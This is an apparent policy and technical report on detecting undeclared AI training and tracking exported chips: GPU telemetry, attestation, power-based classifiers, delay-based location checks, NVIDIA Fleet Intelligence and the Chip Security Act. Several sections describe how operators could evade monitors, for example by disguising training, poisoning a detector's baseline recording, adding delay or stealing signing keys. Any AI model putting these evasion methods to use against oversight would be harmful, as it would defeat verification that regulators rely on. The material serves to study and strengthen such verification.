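Even accurate power readings from a well-protected BMC don't reveal what an accelerator is doing. How much an observer can learn depends on where they measure and who might be trying to deceive them.

### Where to measure

A monitoring program on the host collects the most detail. It can record which user started which program and read the GPU's counters through the driver. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of these counters, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and traffic to and from the host. Someone who controls the operating system can invent these readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that they can also replay old readings from a permitted job while a different job runs.

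The BMC's readings don't depend on the host, but they don't include the names of users or programs, and they may come only once per second.

A DPU or network switch can count traffic and record where it goes, and a power meter can measure electricity use, all from outside the host software. These measurements don't depend on the tenant's honesty, but each device measures only the traffic or power that passes through it.

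| Where | What it measures | Who could falsify it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the host | Users, programs and GPU counters | Anyone who controls the operating system | Transfers that bypass the operating system |
| BMC | Power, energy and temperature of each GPU | Anyone who controls the BMC, the HMC or the GPU's firmware | Users, programs and rapid changes in power |
| DPU | Traffic through its own card | Anyone who controls the card | Traffic through other cards, and the content of encrypted data |
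| Network switch | Traffic on the cables plugged into it | Anyone who administers the switch | Traffic between GPUs in the same server, and the content of encrypted data |
| Power meter | Electricity used by a GPU, a rack or a building | Anyone who controls the meter or can tamper with its wiring | Users, programs and, on a shared meter, which machine used the power |

An operator that distrusts a tenant can rely on everything in the table except the program on the host, as long as the tenant hasn't taken over the BMC or the DPU. A regulator that distrusts the operator can rely on much less, because the operator normally owns the BMC, the switch and the meter. The regulator needs either its own instruments or readings that the operator can't alter.

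Comparing several sources helps in both cases. If the host reports an idle GPU while the BMC reports 650 watts, at least one of them is wrong. To hide a job, a dishonest party has to falsify every record consistently, including any that belong to someone else.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation answers a narrower question: is this device genuine, and is it running firmware that its maker approved? For an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode, the process works like this:

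1. The verifier, who may be a tenant or an inspector, picks a new random number and sends it to the GPU through the host.
2. The GPU collects its *measurements*, which are hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. The GPU puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with a private attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates to check that the key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the key derives from identities embedded in the chip, including a unique one that NVIDIA burns into its fuses during manufacture.
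5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values that NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware.

The random number prevents a dishonest host from saving a good report, loading different firmware and then sending the old report again.

A successful check proves which chip signed the report and what firmware it was running, but not which model the chip is running, for whom or for what purpose. A GPU training an undeclared model returns the same measurements as one analysing hospital scans if their firmware and settings are the same. The main processor can produce a similar report about a confidential virtual machine, which can cover the software the machine started with. However, approved software may be able to load any model after it starts.

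Attestation also covers only the GPUs the verifier knows about. An operator with 1,000 GPUs could register 800 and use the other 200 for undeclared work. The host can block attestation messages, so the verifier has to treat a missing reply as a failed check.

In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on confidential-computing systems with Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips. Intel and AMD replied that these features were not meant to prevent such physical attacks. Attestation with that limit may be acceptable to a tenant who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings, but it is less useful to a regulator because the operator under inspection has physical access to every server.

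### What a day's electricity shows

Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs that can each draw 700 watts, and they average 90 percent of that. In one day they use

1,000 × 0.7 kW × 0.9 × 24 h = 15,120 kWh,

or about 15 megawatt-hours (MWh). The building's meter would show more, because it also includes main processors, fans and cooling. For comparison, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives about 3.6 MWh a day for the training of BLOOM, an open language model.

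If the operator had declared the GPUs idle, 15 MWh would clearly contradict that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts. At 80 watts each, 1,000 idle GPUs would use about 1.9 MWh a day.

The total would not distinguish training from *inference*, the use of a finished model, if both drew the same average power. In practice, their power draw often differs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres in which training came within about 3 percent of the maximum rated power and inference within about 21 percent. But an operator who wants to hide training can cap its power, or raise the power draw of inference by adding pointless work.

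A dishonest operator could also declare some real work and run hidden work alongside it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden work a power meter would fail to rule out. They divide the total energy into three parts:

energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead.

The inspector knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations. The energy per operation is uncertain because it depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, all of which the operator controls. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. An operator can run the declared work using little energy, claim that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work.

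The range is narrower if the inspector can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. Each declared operation then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51. If *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, the energy leaves room for hidden work of up to

*h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 2.14*h* + 0.26.

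The unit is the amount of 16-bit work that the whole machine could do in the same period, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so there is room for at most 2 × (1 − *h*). The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, which gives the operator the most room:

2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.

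In this worst case, the meter readings can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work. This figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the lowest-energy conditions for everything at once, and the lowest-energy hidden operations only multiply zeros. In a practical test, the researchers compared pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, where one job did only declared work and the other included hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 times the machine's capacity, which is still far too much for an inspector to ignore.

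The bound falls to 0.059 if the inspector can re-run the declared work on similar hardware and knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to verify the clock speed, and re-running the work lowers the bound very little if that speed is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the hidden work resembles part of a real language model and that the GPU is never cold. Their energy readings came from the A100's own counter, so an external meter would add some uncertainty.

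### How training differs from inference

Changes in power use over time contain information that the daily total lacks. In training, a GPU runs data through the model, works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference involves only the first step. The weight update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the GPU's power use dips briefly. In a large training run, the GPUs also pause together to exchange results, often about once a second, and the whole building's power use rises and falls with them.

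Researchers have used these differences to train *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Nobody was trying to hide anything in that test, so the result is a poor guide to how well the method would work against a dishonest user.

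Three studies from 2026 tested monitoring against deliberately disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari read GPU counters through the driver once per second. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around one GPU's power cables and took 10 million readings per second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter that measures a whole building's power.

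| Study | Data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU | 98.2% accuracy | Detected 43–87% of training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of one H200 | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | Detected at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | Missed up to 73% of five-minute periods, but caught at least 87% of runs over a day |

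The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different jobs, disguises and definitions of success.

Rahman and Tajdari ran their test as a five-round contest. In each round, they invented new disguises, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. Before retraining, the classifier missed up to 94 percent of this training. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on, and the table shows its results on similar ones left out of its training. An inspector should therefore keep the classifier secret and update it often.

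Larger jobs were harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of training spread over up to eight GPUs, even with a disguise that wasn't in its training data. This is encouraging because the largest AI models need thousands of GPUs, although the researchers tested nothing close to that size.

All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. To guard against a dishonest operator, the GPU would have to protect the readings from tampering and sign them, and the inspector would need proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring program. An operator who wants to monitor a tenant's virtual machine can avoid much of this problem by reading the counters from software that the tenant doesn't control. If the tenant rents the whole server, the operator would have to use the BMC instead. Its documented readings don't cover all nine counters, so the classifier might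 be less accurate there.

False alarms also matter at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of work that wasn't training. If that rate applied to every 30-second period, a GPU used only for inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and 1,000 such GPUs would cause 88,000. The inspector would have to require a stronger signal, or several suspicious periods in a row, before investigating.

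### What it costs to hide training

Disguising training usually makes it slower. Gargiulo and Kulp tried splitting the weight update into pieces, slowing the whole job down, mixing training with inference, and mixing inference with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the full model. These disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training.

LoRA was the hardest to detect because its updates are very short. The extra rule in the table checks for the dip in power that an update causes. LoRA also restricts what the model can learn, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a new one.

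A building's meter can't show such brief dips, but it can show the roughly once-a-second cycle of a large training run. In the simulation, detecting this cycle required at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A BMC that reports power once per second would be too slow to show most of these cycles. An operator using this method would need a faster meter, though not an expensive laboratory instrument.

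The simulated operator had eight ways to hide the cycle. The only one that worked well was to drastically vary the amount of work in each step. This didn't slow the GPUs down, but in small training experiments it took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

The simulation doesn't resolve the method's other weaknesses. Any load with a similar rhythm could cause a false alarm, and a large enough battery between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the cycle completely. The operator might also train in a way that doesn't keep the GPUs in step. Until someone tests the method on a real cluster, the detection rates are best treated as predictions.

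Network traffic is another clue to whether chips are doing training or inference, but it may be a weak one inside a server. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), both benefit from dividing work among nearby chips, so heavy traffic between those chips may not show which is running. A job that occupies thousands of chips for many days is more likely to be training, but an operator could split it into smaller jobs that would not look suspicious.

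### Checking work against a declaration

A monitor can learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, without learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The operator declared that the GPU would either run inference or sit idle. An inspector's probe recorded the current as it did so, and a program learned the pattern from these recordings, with no examples of training workloads.

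The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised an alarm only when it flagged at least three of five consecutive periods, and it produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

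One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if the rate held, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so the method would need further refinement for a large data centre. The test also used a small model with 168 million parameters, and the operator didn't adapt its disguises to the detector.

The main weakness is the original recording. If the inspector forgets to record some of the permitted work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, but at least the inspector will notice. It is worse if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, because the monitor then treats training as normal.

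The inspector sets the alarm threshold with a separate set of recordings, and a small amount of training hidden in them can stop the monitor from detecting a disguised run. The recordings contained 340 five-second periods, or about 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training, or 90 seconds, the monitor detected none of the training in one disguised run. It still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have thought it worked. The inspector therefore has to control what the GPU does during the recording, which may require brief access to the operator's software.

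### Records that an inspector can check later

Inspectors can use a classifier to infer that a GPU is probably training a model, but they would need records of the work itself to learn which model it is and what data it is being trained on.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. The inspector must confirm that the declared jobs ran as described and that no other jobs ran. For the first task, a trusted computer could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. For the second, the inspector could add up the computation the declared jobs needed and compare it with an estimate from power meters. The results on total energy show that this comparison is difficult, because a large amount of hidden work could fit within the uncertainty.

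*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips that would help produce verifiable reports on how much computing power a job used, what data went into it and which training methods the developer chose. Such chips might also let outsiders test a model without getting a copy of its weights.

Some of the hardware needed for monitoring already exists. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and people can reach them through firmware interfaces, so they aren't secure enough to use against a dishonest operator. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

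Equipment outside the chips would also work with existing accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data cable that leaves a data centre. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to an inspector, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The inspector later chooses some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the jobs and check that the results agree. If the operator supplies different data, its hashes won't match those the inspector holds.

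The inspector doesn't have to check every record. If 0.1 percent of them are false, the chance that 3,200 random checks will find at least one is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

The operator also has to be sure that the gateway isn't leaking the operator's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a passive optical splitter, which gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The gateway rewrites parts of each packet and adjusts its timing, so that the operator can't easily hide messages in either.

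This design makes it harder to get the results of a hidden job out of the building, though an operator could still run one. A model is much less useful if its weights can't be moved out and it can't serve outside users. The design works only if every cable passes through a gateway, including those on the management network, because a BMC port is slow but could still carry a model's weights out within hours. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk.

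Repeating a job exactly is difficult too, because the same AI calculation can give slightly different results each time. An inspector has to allow for these differences, and a dishonest operator could use the allowance to hide information.

### Privacy

Confidential computing hides a tenant's work from the operator as well as from intruders. It can protect a hospital's patient records, but also a tenant with something to conceal. The operator could refuse to offer this mode, but it would then lose customers who have good reasons for wanting it.

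A current probe doesn't depend on the GPU's access controls, so it should still work when the GPU is in confidential mode. The encryption might change the pattern of the current, so an inspector would need to test a classifier on GPUs in that mode before relying on it.

A probe can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which people recovered the design of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals from hardware. Fast recordings of a company's GPUs could therefore be valuable to a thief. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, to about 39,000 per second, so an inspector has no reason to keep the full recording. A building meter that takes a few readings per second would probably expose much less.

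Rahman and Tajdari consider GPU counters privacy-preserving because they don't contain a model's weights or its training data. A cloud company could still learn from the counters when a customer is training a model and roughly how large the job is, which is sensitive if the cloud company builds competing models. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware monitoring for surveillance, and that companies could lose trade secrets.

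One way to limit these risks is to release only the answer the inspector needs. For example, a program inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine could measure how much computing power a job used and sign the total. The inspector would use attestation to check that the tenant was running the agreed program, and would learn the total without seeing the model or the data. The tenant and the inspector would first have to agree on the program, and somebody would have to protect the server from physical tampering.

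## Location checks and performance limits on exported chips

An inspector can read a GPU's power use or check its signed firmware report only after finding the GPU. Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers evade the rules by importing chips legally into one country and then moving them to another. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected.

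A location check can reveal that a chip has moved. A performance limit slows the chips that a country may buy, so where they end up matters less.

### Distance from delay

GPS seems the obvious way to find a chip. But according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. *Delay-based location verification*, also called ping-based verification, times a message instead. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. It works like this:

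1. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The host passes the number to the chip, since most GPUs have no network port of their own.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key.
4. The host sends the signed reply back.
5. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.

As in attestation, the random number stops the host from preparing a reply in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most

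200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km.

The signal travels at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A circle of that radius around Singapore contains Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China.

Any other delay widens the circle. Cables rarely run in a straight line, routers take time to forward messages, and the chip takes time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. At 30 milliseconds, the circle around Singapore would include Hong Kong and Guangzhou, so the server could not determine whether the chip was in Malaysia or southern China.

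A smuggler can make the result of a location check useless by deliberately adding delay. But without the chip's key, they can't make a distant chip appear close, because they can't make the signal travel faster.

The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the delay from network congestion. It can also subtract time for signing, but no more than the shortest time that chip model could take to sign. If the server allowed 20 milliseconds and the chip needed only 5, a chip could pass while 1,500 km beyond the permitted distance.

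The radius also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, so a smuggler could use a chain of radio links to send a reply faster than fibre allows. A cautious inspector would use the higher speed, which increases the radius for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 to 1,500 km.

Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside every circle. If two servers 1,500 km apart each get a reply in 10 milliseconds, and signals travel at fibre speed, the chip must be in the overlap of the two circles, which is 500 km wide and about 1,320 km long. More servers also make the check less dependent on one good connection.

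Transformer reports IAPS estimates that location checks would need 100 to 500 new servers near the main data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Some of the new servers may be unnecessary, since a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. These figures exclude the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

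### Silent chips and stolen keys

A smuggler's simplest way to evade the check is to disconnect the GPU from the internet or block the server's messages. The GPU will keep working, so the check is useful only if someone treats a missing response as a warning and follows it up.

An honest owner's chip may also miss a check because it is broken, in a warehouse, or on a secure network without internet access. If 1 percent of a million exported chips missed a monthly check, officials would have 10,000 cases to sort through. They would also need to know which chips to check, and IAPS suggests combining the checks with a central chip register.

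A stolen key is worse than a missing reply because the chip appears to pass the location check. With a copy of the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could sign replies on behalf of a GPU in China, and both the delay and the signature would look right. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its key, and a smuggler would have the GPU for as long as that takes. The risk is realistic, since the TEE.fail attack on attestation in 2025 also depended on physical access. But if every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless a single flaw exposed many of them.

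Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised up to 100 percent of GPUs in small tests. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, including chips that have aged, and resist attempts to imitate a fingerprint.

Even a correct location doesn't identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company that rents GPUs abroad doesn't need to smuggle chips. The US Commerce Department introduced rules on this kind of remote access in November 2026, but a location check can't show whether a cloud company is following them.

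### What Fleet Intelligence can prove

NVIDIA announced its own tracking software in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that reports their GPUs' health, power use and location to a dashboard. At the time, NVIDIA said the service was optional and the program could not change a GPU's settings. It also said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

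Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some NVIDIA customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. NVIDIA announced a wider requirement on 30 November. Some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI will have to use the service to show US auditors which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA says more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered.

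NVIDIA gave no timetable in its announcement and didn't explain how auditors would confirm a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties.

Most of Fleet Intelligence runs on the host. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows that the program gets its readings through the GPU driver and DCGM, the monitoring software that a tenant with full rights can delete. A setting controls whether the program sends the readings to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Usage* documents one command that an administrator can use to stop the program and another to withdraw the machine from the service.

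Fleet Intelligence also collects a signed attestation report from the GPU, which NVIDIA checks on its own servers daily or on request. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits this feature to Blackwell and newer GPUs on machines that aren't in confidential-computing mode. On an H100 or H200, Fleet Intelligence relies entirely on software that the owner controls.

| Information | Where it comes from | What an uncooperative owner can do |
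|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature and use | Program on the host, through the driver | Stop it or send false readings |
| Name of the site | A label that the operator enters | Enter a false one |
| Identity and firmware, on Blackwell and newer | Report signed by the GPU | Block it, but not alter it without the key |
| Identity and firmware, on Hopper | Program on the host | Stop it or send false information |
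| Delay to NVIDIA's servers | Not publicly documented in detail | Add delay; perhaps also falsify the result |

The evidence about location is the hardest to assess. In December 2025, TRT World cited an NVIDIA official as saying that the software could estimate a GPU's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA's servers. The manual for the released program describes a "compute zone", a label the operator enters for a group of machines. A dishonest operator could label machines in Shenzhen as being in Kuala Lumpur.

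A delay measurement would be much better evidence if NVIDIA's server timed a reply signed by the GPU than if the program on the host measured the delay and reported it, because the owner could change the reported number. It is unclear from the published descriptions which method NVIDIA uses.

Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, when the software was entirely optional, that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. The new requirement gives NVIDIA more leverage over cloud companies that want to keep buying its chips. If their GPUs disappear from the service, NVIDIA can ask why and send someone to look. That leverage won't deter a shell company that closes after a single shipment. The 100,000 GPUs covered are also fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years, and companies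 willing to enrol are probably not the main smugglers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would legally require checks on exported chips. The original text, published by the House China Select Committee, defines covered chips by their export classification. It also presents the checks as a way to relax other controls, so that partner countries could receive larger shipments with less delay.

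The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares this version, from March 2026, with the original and criticises its longer deadlines:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
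| The Commerce Department must issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| The department must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| The department can require the stronger mechanisms | It must | It may, within two years of finishing the assessment |

A later House amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, kept the one-year deadline for the first requirement.

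Under the March text, a "chip security mechanism" can be a software, firmware, hardware or physical measure, including regular audits at the buyer's site, so it doesn't have to be in the chip. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee's website also lists regular certifications by US companies. Delay-based checks are another option, and the Commerce Department would decide which methods to require.

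The duty to report failed checks is important because it covers chips that stop responding. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't gone to a prohibited country, the responsible company would have to tell the department after a reasonable time for repairs. A smuggler who unplugged a chip would therefore trigger a report, if the company obeyed the law.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a dishonest owner could move equipment before the inspectors arrive. But the wording also allows surprise visits, and the Commerce Department could require them in its detailed rules.

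The bill would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. It would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China, because nobody there is likely to add a tracking mechanism to them.

The bill reportedly concerns locating chips, not disabling them. Infobae describes this as a limitation, since officials could learn that a chip had reached a prohibited country but couldn't turn it off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes from the 2025 version only bars interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause wouldn't prevent a chip maker from adding either one voluntarily.

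### Whether tracking is feasible, and at what cost

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled NVIDIA representatives telling him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account.

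NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that the company considers some form of tracking practical, but it doesn't show that the tracking would work against a determined smuggler. The industry's objection is weak if it means that timing signed messages is impractical, because people have already demonstrated this on H100s. It is stronger as a warning about the difficulty of running a secure system for chips in many countries.

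*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed comparison of methods for checking chip location. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judged each method on whether officials can verify and repeat it, and on how accurate and secure it is. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. The methods that fell short on security included video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, and inventory software.

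The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. According to Tavenner, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in all of them. The result depends on the researchers' assumptions, but its consistency suggests that no single assumption within the range they tried is responsible for it. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results, because a failed check doesn't show who has the chip or why it didn't respond.

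CSET expects location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and "significant shortcomings". It recommends that one organisation track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent, government-certified organisation run the servers. NVIDIA runs the central service in Fleet Intelligence, so the company that profits from selling the chips would also be responsible for noticing that the customer had moved them.

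The bill would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026. If the Commerce Department accepted ordinary inventory software, companies could comply with a method that CSET considers insufficiently secure.

Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, with few changes. Congress still had to release the bill's final text and pass it, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law. If it became law in December 2026 with its one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

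### Limits in silicon and limits in firmware

US export rules also depend on how fast a chip is. A company can sell an older model that falls below the limit, or make a slower version of a new one. Buyers of the slower version have a reason to try to restore the missing speed, and their chance of success depends on where the chip's speed is restricted.

Performance limits are hardest to remove when they are built into the silicon. In 2025, NVIDIA was reportedly designing a chip for China called the B30A, with one large piece of silicon instead of the B300's two. The publication Transformer put its performance at about half that of the B300. Software cannot restore circuits the manufacturer left out. A manufacturer can also make a full-sized chip and permanently disconnect parts of it at the factory, for instance with fuses. This is cheaper than designing a new chip, and it is secure if nothing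 can reconnect those parts or make the chip ignore the fuses.

A performance limit set in firmware, such as a low clock speed or disabled links between chips, leaves the faster circuits in working order. To remove the limit, the owner has to run different firmware or exploit a flaw in the existing version. Signature checks and rollback protection make it difficult to run different firmware. But one flaw could unlock every chip of that model, and owners outside the manufacturer's reach could refuse the update that fixed it.

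A limit in the driver is even weaker, because the owner's administrator controls the driver. Power limits that an operator sets through the BMC can restrain a tenant, but they have a similar weakness here because the server's foreign owner also controls the BMC.

One advantage of firmware limits is that the manufacturer can change them after a sale. In 2022, NVIDIA introduced the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with slower links to other GPUs (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). NVIDIA said the chip could not be programmed to exceed the export limit. A year later, the US government extended its rules to cover the A800, but the chips already in China kept their original performance. An adjustable limit might have allowed NVIDIA to reduce it, but only if the owners had installed new firmware, which they had no reason to do.

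Unlike location checks, performance limits need no registry and no contact with the chip after export. An official can test a sample before shipment. However, a limit on each chip doesn't restrict a buyer's total computing power. Two half-speed chips can do roughly the work of one full-speed chip if the job divides easily, although the buyer spends more on electricity and equipment. Slower links between chips are more of an obstacle to large training runs, where the chips constantly exchange results.

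### The Lite Hash Rate precedent

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict one use of its chips while leaving others at full speed. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and gamers couldn't find them in shops. That February, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. NVIDIA later called cards with this kind of limit "Lite Hash Rate", after the hash calculations that miners perform. The limit relied on the driver, the card's firmware and the chip working together.

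The limit on the RTX 3060 first failed in March 2021, when NVIDIA released a test driver that accidentally removed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies. It introduced a revised limit on new cards that May. Developers of mining software gradually recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it claimed restored full speed on most of the affected cards. In September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that doesn't need mining, which removed the reason for the limit.

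The limit therefore lasted about 15 months before outsiders largely defeated it, though it may have discouraged some miners in that time. An export limit would have to last much longer because an AI chip can remain useful for years. The people trying to remove the limit could also include well-funded companies and governments.

Lite Hash Rate is an imperfect precedent for export limits because it had to distinguish mining from games, while an export limit can slow every calculation equally, whatever the program. Newer data-centre GPUs also check their firmware differently from the gaming cards of 2021. The precedent is most relevant to proposals for chips that would run most programs normally but slow down or block AI training. Such a chip would have to detect training even when its owner disguised it, and protect the limit from removal.

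## Licences and remote disabling by manufacturers or governments

A location check can expose a smuggled chip and a performance limit can slow it down, but the chip still works. Disabling it would require either a way to send it an "off" command or a design that stops the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. NVIDIA denies that its chips contain either mechanism. The Chinese government has publicly doubted that denial, while some US researchers and politicians want chip makers to add such mechanisms.

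### The dispute over the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20, a slower version of the H100, for the Chinese market after the US tightened its export rules in late 2023. The US government stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and data regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way around a product's normal security controls.

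Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice, which gives two reasons for summoning NVIDIA. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. These reasons concern a proposal for future chips and what NVIDIA is able to build, and the regulator mentioned no test of an H20.

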